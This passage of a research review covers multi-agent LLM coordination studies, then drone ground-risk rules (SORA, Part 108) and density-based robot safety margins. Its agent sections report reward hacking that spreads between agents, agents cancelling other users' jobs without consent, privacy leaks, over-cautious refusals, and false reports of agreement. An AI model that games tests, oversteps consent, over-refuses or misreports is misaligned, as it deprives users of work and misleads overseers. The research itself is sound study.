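Most of the models in these tests date from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable, but that doesn't guarantee they coordinate better. In the simulated office, output had almost no correlation with a model's general ability (r = 0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a link. In the neighbour networks, stronger models did better, but the tests with 20 to 100 agents used only one model, a fairly weak one.

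*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Teams of agents explore, trade, build and fight in a survival game. Some goals require two or more agents to act on the same target at the same time, and others require one agent to finish what another started before time runs out. The game scores these goals separately from ordinary ones, as a percentage of the maximum reward.

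On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the ordinary reward and 4.2% of the coordination reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned only slightly more of the ordinary reward, 13.8%, but 17.5% of the coordination reward, about as much as the best teams trained specifically on the game for a billion steps. Three of the researchers played one session on the same setting and earned 22.1% of the total reward after 455 of the 10,000 possible steps, compared with 15.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

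The main comparison varies how closely agents must coordinate, not how many there are. Tighter requirements made no clear difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had coordination scores of 18.0%, 23.4% and 17.5% on the easy, medium and hard settings. Tessera and colleagues found that being able to communicate contributed most to coordination. They also tested teams of different models, which should be less likely to share mistakes. These teams earned more of the ordinary reward than single-model teams, but less of the coordination reward.

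## What changes when parties have different interests or copy each other?

Having to coordinate lowers the performance of groups of LLM agents even when they share a goal. When they work for people who want different things, some of those people may also not get what they want. Agents that read each other's work can copy its faults, so several agents can repeat one bad decision.

### One agent, several users

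A chief executive might order the company's assistant to stop developing a product while an engineer asks it to continue. The assistant has to track who said what, whose instruction takes priority and who may see confidential files. Chat models mostly learn from conversations with a single user, so developers usually put everyone's messages in the single user slot, labelled with each sender's name.

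Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on three jobs:

- **Settling conflicts.** The model chooses which instructions to follow, based on each user's authority, and carries them out.
- **Keeping information apart.** It gives restricted information to authorised users and refuses everyone else, including people who lie about having permission.
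- **Arranging meetings.** It finds a time that suits every required participant, some of whom reveal their availability only when asked.

Conflicts between users made nearly all the models worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, was 94% when users agreed and 87% when they didn't. Some models also leaked more private information as conversations went on, with Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falling from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it gave authorised users the information they were entitled to only 60% of the time.

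Scheduling meetings was the hardest task, and even the best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded only 80% of the time. In one failure, Llama-3-70B announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although a participant had told it that time was impossible because of system maintenance.

Yang and colleagues report the effect of group size only for scheduling meetings. Success fell and conversations got longer as groups grew from 2 to 20 users. Larger groups also have more calendars to fit together, which makes the task harder regardless of who speaks. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the participants and calendars the same and had one organiser speak for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across four models, so keeping track of separate people seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

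Some of that gain may come from the test itself, because another language model played the users, and a single simulated organiser has fewer chances to give a confusing answer than several simulated participants. When the researchers used a weaker model to play the users, success fell by 3 to 28 points.

More users didn't always mean more leaks. Removing the other users from the access tests raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score from 78% to 90% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 100% to 68%. All four models served authorised users better when they dealt with them one at a time. In groups, GPT-5.2 failed to give about 40% of authorised users what they asked for, so its perfect privacy score may partly reflect excessive caution.

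### One agent for each user

If every user has their own agent, no agent has to decide between users, but the users' interests still conflict. Suppose four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens overnight. Each has one job that needs 50 million tokens and is worthless unless it finishes. The jobs are worth 10, 8, 3 and 2 points. An agent acting for all four would run the first two jobs and earn 18 points. If four separate agents each start their own user's job and split the budget equally, each job gets 25 million tokens, so none finishes and the group earns 0.

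An agent that withdraws leaves its own user with nothing. If it stays, its user gets something when two of the others withdraw. A single withdrawal doesn't help the group either, because three jobs with 33 million tokens each still don't finish. Every agent can therefore act sensibly for its own user while none of the jobs finish.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated conflicts like this in 77 scenarios. In one, four researchers' agents shared a budget of 100 million tokens for jobs that needed 288 million. The table compares one agent serving all users with a team of agents, one per user, that can message each other. In the first two rows, the score is the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. In the other two, it is the share of cases that went well.

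| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for research jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for testing software before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar with urgent patients | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group meal or trip with one special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

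Teams did worse in all four settings, but self-interest explains only part of this. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' research jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because it freed tokens for jobs that could finish.

A more basic problem was that many agents did nothing. In research teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took at least one action. In teams of 16, only 10% of Sonnet 5 agents and 25% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did. An agent determined to win tokens for its user would have acted. Larger teams also scored lower, which Paliskara and colleagues link to inactivity, late starts and especially tokens spent on jobs that never finished. But the scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may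 not be the only cause.

In the meal and trip scenarios, agents often placed the order too soon. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the request in its context in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model, because it could place the order before a waiting message arrived.

The best remedy depended on the setting. On research jobs, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised scores at every team size. For meals and trips, letting only a lead agent place the order hardly helped. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed runs, 47% succeeded with a lead and 46% with no change. The success rate rose to 73% when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

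In the clinic, three extra instructions, including one to book urgent patients for the same day, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%. The single agent's rate was lower, at 84%, but it worked without those instructions. Much of the loss in these settings therefore seems avoidable, even when users' interests conflict.

### When safety is nobody's job

Agents can neglect a shared responsibility even when their interests don't conflict. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for people's tendency to hold back when someone else could step in.

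Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this in software projects. They had either one agent or a team of nine build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so the program had to catch at least 27, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

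Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With Sonnet 4.6, the share was about one point lower. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone, or in a team on another task, was therefore a poor guide to how safely it would work in a team.

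Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. They account for only 16% of the gap on the news task, and that could be chance. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis gap but not for most of the news gap.

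The next table shows how much each change improved the team's safety score, averaged over the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change to the team | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
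| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing the work. The document didn't lead agents to test more, so it probably helped by making each of them more cautious. The lead worked well on the sepsis task but made almost no difference to the news recommender. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable option.

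Group chat was much less reliable than it looks from its averages. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

The basic software team always had nine agents, so the study can't show whether a team of four would have been safer. The agents also had no way to discuss problems, which may have made the team perform unusually poorly.

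### How cheating spreads

An agent's actions can also change what others consider acceptable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

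The basic experiment worked like this:

1. An agent gets a programming problem with a faulty test, so every correct program fails.
2. The instructions forbid writing code specifically to pass the test. An honest agent submits a correct program that fails or reports the problem.
3. A cheating agent makes its program return the wrong answer that the test expects.
4. The system labels any program that passes as "accepted" and adds it to a record that teammates can read.

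GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that difference could come from the problems, since agents are probably more likely to cheat on the same ones as their teammates. But Vaid also planted accepted cheats in the record, and in one such test all 84 agents copied them.

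When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without a bad example to copy. Models varied widely. An example of one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. A rejected program still shows others how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the example cheat had no label, and 82% if the system had already accepted it.

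The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

### Why failures stop being independent

The formula for independent encounters assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, which isn't true when agents copy each other. Suppose four agents each have a 7% chance of cheating when they haven't seen another agent cheat. If they act independently, all four cheat about once in 42,000 tasks. If each one also has a 94% chance of copying any accepted cheat it sees, all four cheat in about 21% of tasks. The chance that at least one agent cheats is 25% in both cases. Testing agents alone would therefore predict how often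 at least one cheats, but greatly underestimate how often all four do. Teammates are also a poor safeguard, because they may copy a cheat instead of catching it.

Failures can be linked even when agents can't see each other's choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between services that could fulfill at most eight requests in total. When all nine received the same random number, they tended to make the same choice and left capacity unused. Giving them different numbers reduced the waste. In two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often whether the numbers were the same or different, so testing agents individually would not have revealed the problem.

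### Does headcount or the number of connections matter more?

Team size alone made almost no difference. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. Seeing more cheats had a larger effect. GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate rose from 58% when one accepted cheat was visible to 68% when three were.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network was set to cheat and 64 to stay honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Early warnings from the honest agents kept that share to 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

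That contrast probably overstates the effect of copying. In the first round, at most six agents per network could see the planted cheat, about 3% of the 191 whose behaviour wasn't fixed. Since 11% cheated, at least 8% of those without a cheating neighbour must have cheated. The overall figure of 2% may be lower because it includes a second problem on which nobody cheated. Many of the early cheaters may have been reacting to honest neighbours' failures. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest programs fail, while none of those who saw an empty record did.

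Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, give more direct evidence about connections. They trained agents that learned to cheat, then showed those agents' programs to ordinary agents as examples. With 3, 5 and 10 examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used one kind of cheat in 52%, 74% and 85% of its programs. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% throughout. Extra examples did not consistently change how often Claude Opus 4.7 used a second, more obvious kind of cheat.

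Hu and colleagues also modelled how cheating passes along a chain of agents. While cheats are rare, their assumptions imply that each step multiplies the share of cheating programs by about

growth = k × a / s

Here k is the number of earlier programs each agent sees, a is its chance of cheating when exactly one of them cheats, and s is its chance of producing a program that passes when none do. If a is 10% and s is 80%, the growth is 0.6 with five examples, so cheating dies out. With ten examples and the same a, it is 1.25, so cheating spreads. The total number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. Harder problems lower s and so raise the growth, which fits the researchers' finding that cheating persisted more on hard tasks.

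The number of connections may therefore matter more than the number of agents, but Vaid's experiment can't confirm this because every agent had six neighbours. Cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to show that this difference was real. A better test would keep the 256 agents and vary how many neighbours each one sees.

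The number of agents can matter a lot when any two of them may meet. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated agents that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word, using response probabilities taken from real models. In small groups, a few lucky early matches could decide which word everyone adopted. In larger groups, luck averaged out, and above a certain size, all groups that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

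Groups didn't always settle on the word that individual agents preferred. For one pair of words, individual Llama agents leaned towards the first, but groups of six or more favoured the second. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also varied group size, from 20 to 500 agents, and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly stronger.

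## How do drone rules already use population density?

In most of the experiments so far, density matters because it makes agents fail more often. Drone regulators use population density mainly to account for how many people a crash could hit. The most detailed method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS (2024), an international group of aviation authorities, published version 2.5. JARUS can't make law, so each country's authority decides whether to adopt or adapt the method. The United States has proposed a simpler system with five density categories.

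### How SORA sets a ground risk class

SORA covers flights that are too risky for the most basic drone rules but don't need the full certification required for passenger aircraft. Its target is less than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who aren't involved in the flight. JARUS chose this figure so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do.

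An operator finds the ground risk class in four steps:

1. Mark out the area where the drone will fly, with extra room for recovering from minor problems.
2. Add a buffer in which the drone should come down if it leaves that area out of control. A simple starting point is a buffer as wide as the drone flies high.
3. Find the highest population density anywhere inside the buffer's outer edge.
4. Look up the class in a table, using that density and the drone's size and top speed.

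Because the class depends on the highest density along the route, a route over ten kilometres of farmland and one housing estate is classed by the density of the housing estate. The table below shows the classes for three of SORA's five drone sizes. Size means the wingspan or, for a drone with several rotors, the greatest distance between blade tips.

| People per square kilometre | Typical area | 1-metre drone | 3-metre drone | 8-metre drone |
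|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bystanders | Closed site | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Below 5 | Forest or desert | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 to 50 | Small farms | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 50 to 500 | Houses on one-acre plots | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 500 to 5,000 | Suburbs | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | City centres | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Above 50,000 | Stadium crowds | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

Each column also has a speed limit, which is 25 metres per second for the one-metre drone. A drone that weighs no more than 250 grams and stays within that speed is in class 1 wherever it flies.

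SORA's top density band starts at 0.05 people per square metre, normally averaged over squares at least 200 metres wide. That is about 2,000 people in a 200-metre square. The sparsest group of runs at the Lausanne markets averaged 0.08 people per square metre, but that figure covers only the area near the robot.

### Why one class means a factor of ten

The expected number of deaths depends on how often the drone crashes and how many people each crash kills:

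deaths per hour = crashes per hour × people per square metre × area hit × chance that a person hit dies

Suppose a crash hits an area of 10 square metres and kills everyone in it. At 500 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.005 people on average, so there is one death per 200 crashes. To meet the target, the drone can crash at most once every 5,000 hours. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, there is one death per 20 crashes, and the limit becomes one crash every 50,000 hours. Each density band's upper limit is ten times that of the band below, so moving up one class means the drone should lose control about a tenth as often.

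Larger drones start in a higher class because they hit a larger area. If that area grows with the square of the wingspan, a three-metre drone hits nine times the area of a one-metre drone, which raises it by about one class.

Bands this wide put some very different places in the same class. A one-metre drone is in class 5 at both 501 and 4,999 people per square kilometre, although the risk differs tenfold. At 5,001 it moves up to class 6, with almost no change in risk.

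### From risk class to safeguards

SORA also gives each flight an air risk class, from a to d, that reflects how often the drone would typically meet a crewed aircraft. The class depends on altitude, nearby airports, whether air traffic controllers manage the airspace, and whether it lies over a city or the countryside. Class a is for airspace that crewed aircraft hardly ever use, such as parts of Alaska.

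The ground and air classes together determine an assurance level from I to VI. A higher level means that the authority needs more confidence that the drone will stay under control. These are the levels for a one-metre drone:

| People per square kilometre | Ground class | Air class a | Air class b | Air class c | Air class d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 2 | I | II | IV | VI |
| 5 to 50 | 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
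| 50 to 500 | 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 500 to 5,000 | 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| Above 50,000 | 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

In the emptiest airspace, each step up in population density raises the assurance level by one. In class c airspace, density makes no difference until it passes 5,000 people per square kilometre. In class d, the drone needs the highest level at any population density.

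The assurance level determines how strictly an operator must meet 17 safety objectives, covering areas such as crew training, maintenance and the radio link. At level I, the operator has to show that it meets eight of them to a low standard, while at level VI it has to meet all 17 to a high standard. For a low standard, the operator can usually just declare that it complies. A medium standard usually requires evidence from tests or past flights, and a high standard requires verification by a competent third party.

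The assurance levels correspond to maximum rates of losing control, but JARUS says the levels themselves are not quantitative. An operator moves up a level by meeting stricter objectives and doesn't have to measure a tenfold fall in crashes. It is therefore an assumption that moving up a level makes a drone ten times as reliable.

### How operators can lower the class

Operators can reduce the ground risk class in four ways:

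- **Shelter:** buildings protect the people inside from a drone that can't break through a roof (one or two classes).
- **Restrictions:** the drone flies only at places and times with fewer people (one or two classes).
- **Observation:** the crew watches the ground during the flight and keeps the drone away from people (one class).
- **Softer impact:** a parachute, for example, makes a crash less deadly (one or two classes).

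A measure that removes 90% of the risk cancels out a tenfold increase in density, so it lowers the class by one. Removing 99% lowers it by two. Halving the risk doesn't lower the class by itself, but an authority may accept several partial measures together. If one removes 60% of the risk and another removes 75% of what is left, 10% remains.

For example, a one-metre drone over a city centre starts in class 6 and needs assurance level V in the emptiest airspace. If shelter and a parachute each lower the class by one, the drone drops to class 4 and level III. The operator must then recheck the buffer, because a drone under a parachute can drift. Measures that keep people out of the way can't lower the class below that of a closed site, which has no bystanders. If the final class is above 7, the flight is outside SORA and may need full certification.

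Under SORA, the operator also accounts for people beyond the buffer, in case the drone flies away. This outer area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. The operator uses the area's average population density instead of its highest, because a runaway drone could go in any direction.

A one-metre drone at level I or II needs only basic containment (safeguards against flying away) if the outer area averages below 50,000 people per square kilometre and there is no outdoor crowd above 40,000 within a kilometre. A crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 requires medium containment, and a larger crowd requires high containment. At level IV and above, basic containment is enough in all these cases, since the drone should already be less likely to get out of control.

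### Part 108 in the United States

The FAA (2025), the US aviation regulator, published its proposal for Part 108 on 7 August 2025. The rule would cover drones flying beyond their operator's sight, at up to 400 feet above the ground. It has five categories, and from Category 3 upwards, each keeps the requirements of the one before. *Part 108 Explained*, from the training company Pilot Institute, summarises the categories as follows.

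| Category | People nearby | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile | Stay 50 feet from people who aren't taking part |
| 2 | A group of 10 or more within a mile | Don't use unlicensed radio links |
| 3 | A group of 25 or more within a mile | Check the planned flight against other drones' plans and resolve any overlap |
| 4 | A group of 100 or more within half a mile | Hold an operating certificate |
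| 5 | A group of 2,500 or more within half a mile | Automatically detect and avoid aircraft that don't broadcast their position |

These thresholds are group sizes, so they don't translate directly into SORA's bands. Ten people within a mile could mean an average of only 1.2 per square kilometre, and 2,500 within half a mile could mean about 1,200, which would count as suburban under SORA. The group itself could be far denser, depending on how much ground it covers.

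According to *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, by the law firm Pillsbury, operators with only a permit could fly in areas up to Category 3. Flights in Categories 4 and 5 would need an operating certificate, which involves a closer FAA review and a formal safety management system. As in SORA, heavier aircraft face tighter limits on where they can fly. Pilot Institute lists a delivery permit for up to 100 drones of 55 pounds each in areas up to Category 3, and a farming permit for drones of up to 1,320 pounds in Category 1 only.

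The categories add specific requirements, whereas SORA assigns a score that operators can lower with measures of their choice. There is also a ban at the top of the scale. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators could fly drones over people in general, but not over large outdoor crowds, such as those at concerts or matches.

Some operators worry that the rule would allow less than their current waivers do. Zoldi reports in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* that the density categories were among the provisions that raised concern at an industry summit.

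The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Congress had given the FAA until 7 December to finish it (Gayed, 2026, *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*).

### What the density figures assume

In both systems, ground density mainly measures how many people a failure could hit, not how likely the drone is to fail. SORA's ground risk table works best if a drone is equally likely to crash over a field and over a city. Ten times the density then means ten times the risk, and one extra class accounts for the increase. But if tall buildings blocked the radio link and made a crash twice as likely, the risk would be 20 times as high, and one extra class would not be enough. SORA's safety objectives also cover radio links and difficult flying conditions, so the density table isn't the only protection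 against this.

The air risk class, by contrast, concerns likelihood, because a drone in busier airspace meets other aircraft more often. But it covers only crewed aircraft, since JARUS left collisions between drones to a future version. Heavy delivery-drone traffic therefore wouldn't raise the class, even though conflicts can grow much faster than traffic, as they did in the simulations of Rome's airspace.

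SORA also counts only deaths. JARUS reasons that authorities record deaths reliably, but countries differ in how seriously they take damage to infrastructure. An authority that cares about privacy or damage to a power station has to assess those risks separately.

### How the map can change the answer

Population maps divide the ground into square cells, and the size of the cells can change the risk class. For a house with four residents in the middle of empty fields, the table shows the density of the cell that contains the house and the risk class for a one-metre drone.

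| Width of cell | People per square kilometre | Ground risk class |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 1,600 | 5 |
| 200 metres | 100 | 4 |
| 400 metres | 25 | 3 |
| 1 kilometre | 4 | 2 |

On the finest map, the field appears as densely populated as a suburb. Since SORA uses the highest density in the area, this one cell would set the class for the whole flight.

Large cells can cause the opposite error. If 3,000 people attend a fair in a field 200 metres square, the density there is 75,000 per square kilometre, and a one-metre drone is in class 7. In a one-kilometre cell with nobody else in it, the same crowd averages 3,000 per square kilometre, and the drone is in class 5.

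JARUS therefore recommends larger cells for higher flights. It suggests cells at least 200 metres wide for flights up to 500 feet, 400 metres for flights up to 1,000 feet and 1 kilometre for flights up to 2,500 feet. This makes sense because a drone that fails higher up can come down over a wider area. If the official map uses smaller cells, JARUS advises the authority to average the densities over cells of the suggested size. Under this advice, the lone house puts a drone in class 4 for flights up to 500 feet and class 3 for flights up to 1,000 feet, although the higher flight may also need a wider buffer that takes in more houses.

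An operator who finds a mistake in the map can offer satellite images, a site inspection or local knowledge as evidence, and the authority decides whether to accept the correction. If no suitable map exists, the authority can use written descriptions such as "areas of small farms". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since published separate advice on fixed population maps, *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025).

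Density also changes by the hour. An office district may have 10,000 people per square kilometre at noon and 400 at midnight, a difference of two SORA classes. The FAA proposes to use a map called LandScan USA for Part 108, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory produces the map and estimates daytime and night-time populations separately, with different models for groups such as residents, workers, students and shoppers.

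LandScan gives the population of each cell as a whole number, which limits its precision in sparse areas. If a cell were 100 metres wide, one person in it would mean a density of 100 people per square kilometre, so no inhabited cell could fall into SORA's two lowest bands without averaging.

SORA treats flying at quieter hours as a restriction that can lower the ground risk class, so the operator has to justify it separately from the population density map. Even separate day and night figures would miss the crowd at a football match or a weekly market. For the area just outside the planned flight, JARUS tells operators to have a procedure for finding out about large scheduled outdoor gatherings within a kilometre.

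## Should an agent's safety margin depend on density?

The case for stricter safeguards in denser places is at least as strong for robots and LLM agents as for drones, because they often also fail more as their surroundings fill up. But keeping more distance from people, the most obvious margin, can leave a robot in a crowd with nowhere to go. Lower speed, stricter checks or staying out of the crowd may work better.

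### The case for a margin that grows

The expected harm from a trip has three parts:

expected harm = encounters × failures per encounter × harm per failure

If the margin is fixed, doubling the density doubles the encounters and therefore the expected harm, even if nothing else changes, and often something else does. In the simulated corridor, Grzeskowiak and colleagues found that a sparse crowd could avoid a robot that ignored it, but that this robot's collision risk rose in dense crowds. At the Lausanne markets, Paez-Granados and colleagues found that density near the robot roughly tripled between the sparsest and densest groups of runs, while "virtual collisions", which don't require physical contact, rose about fourfold, from 2.9 to 12.1 per run.

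How much should the margin grow? Suppose each extra centimetre of distance cuts failures by the same proportion:

failures per encounter = A × e^(−m/s)

Here m is the margin, A is the failure rate with no margin, and s is the distance over which failures fall by a factor of e (about 2.7). Encounters are proportional to density ρ, so expected harm stays constant only if ρ × e^(−m/s) does. When density rises from ρ₀ to ρ, this requires

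extra margin = s × ln(ρ/ρ₀)

For example, suppose a robot keeps 50 centimetres from people at a density of 0.05 people per square metre, and s is 20 centimetres. At ten times the density, it needs 96 centimetres, which is 46 more. Each further tenfold increase adds another 46 centimetres, much as each tenfold density band adds one drone risk class. If failures per encounter at a given distance also rise tenfold, the extra margin doubles to 92 centimetres.

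The formula works only if distance prevents failures. If a robot hits people because its camera doesn't detect them, s is very large and no practical margin is enough.

### Why more distance can backfire

A wider margin uses up floor that the crowd has already reduced. If people are scattered at random, the share of the floor at least m metres from everyone is

free share = e^(−πρm²)

For a margin of 1.2 metres, this is e^(−4.52ρ).

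| People per square metre | Floor at least 0.5 metres from everyone | Floor at least 1.2 metres from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 99% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 64% |
| 0.55 | 65% | 8% |
| 1 | 46% | 1% |

At 0.5 people per square metre, the robot in the example could use 68% of the floor with its old margin but only 24% with the new one. According to percolation theory, the free space between randomly placed circles breaks up into separate pockets once it falls below about a third of the area. In a large crowd standing still, the new margin, meant to keep the risk constant, would therefore trap the robot in one pocket. Moving people open new gaps, so a robot that can wait may still get through.

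A robot may have no clear route even when most of the floor is clear. In the simulated factory in *EvoPlan*, the robot could no longer stay 1.2 metres from everyone once density exceeded about 0.016 people per square metre. At that density, 93% of the floor should still be at least 1.2 metres from anyone. But the strip within 1.2 metres of a straight 64-metre path would contain two or three people on average, and only about 8% of such paths would be clear.

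People can also cross a margin themselves. *EvoPlan* reports four runs of a real robot with a 1-metre clearance limit in which a person stepped into the robot's path and came within 3 to 33 centimetres of it.

Relaxing the margin in dense crowds may even be safer. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained simulated robots among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 by 3 metre arena, then tested them with up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. During training, the robots lost points for coming too close to people. With 21 pedestrians, robots trained with a fixed penalty reached the goal without a collision in 80.4% of runs, compared with 86.4% for robots whose penalty for each person shrank as more people surrounded them. Results with the fixed penalty varied a lot between training runs, so the benefit of shrinking it is uncertain, but there was no sign that keeping it fixed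 made the robots safer.

### Speed as a margin

A slower robot needs less room to stop. Factories already use this in a method called speed and separation monitoring, which requires the distance D between a person and a robot to satisfy

D ≥ vT + v²/2a + u(T + v/a) + C

The robot moves at speed v, takes T seconds to react and then brakes at rate a. Meanwhile, the person approaches at speed u, and C allows for sensor error. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, give the highest speed that satisfies this rule:

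top speed = √(u² + (aT)² + 2a(D − C)) − aT − u

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, moved the formulas for this distance into a mandatory annex, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

The rule doesn't include density, but it depends on the distance to the nearest person, which density affects. In a random crowd of density ρ, that distance averages 1/(2√ρ). The table applies the rule at this average distance, using the robot-arm settings from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026): a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and an allowance of 25 centimetres.

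| People per square metre | Average distance to nearest person | Top speed if people approach at 1.6 metres per second | Top speed if they approach at 0.5 metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.58 metres | 1.08 metres per second | 1.78 metres per second |
| 0.55 | 0.67 metres | 0.22 metres per second | 0.71 metres per second |
| 1 | 0.50 metres | 0.01 metres per second | 0.41 metres per second |

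If the robot has to assume that everyone might walk briskly towards it, it practically stops at 1 person per square metre, but it can keep going if it can assume that people will move slowly. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues note that pedestrians do walk more slowly when they have less space in front of them, so assuming slow movement is often more realistic in a crowd. That assumption would be dangerous if someone started running.

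Slowing down also reduces how much work a robot completes. In simulations by Parma and colleagues, an arm that followed the standard rule averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps in 15,000 seconds. A controller that predicted people's movements and could swerve completed 994 laps, though it strayed far from its planned path. The delay can be small, however. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a stop zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed added only 11% to production time. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) found that raising the speed limit in simulated crowds led to more collisions but fewer timeouts.

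Another option is to make contact less harmful. Tonola and colleagues describe a second factory method that lets a moving robot touch a person as long as the force stays below a limit set for the part of the body it touches. The Lausanne robot uses a similar idea. This margin takes up no floor space, but it doesn't suit a robot that carries hot soup or a sharp tool.

Some factories could set their safety margins by where people stand. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system that tracks workers with a camera, maps the areas they use most and proposes new safety zones and speeds for the robot.

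### Margins based on prediction errors

A robot can also base its margin on how wrong its recent predictions were. Conformal prediction does this without assuming a particular distribution of errors. Suppose a robot has made 99 predictions of where a pedestrian would be one second later. It sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 60 centimetres. If the next error comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, the pedestrian will be within 60 centimetres of the predicted position at least 90% of the time.

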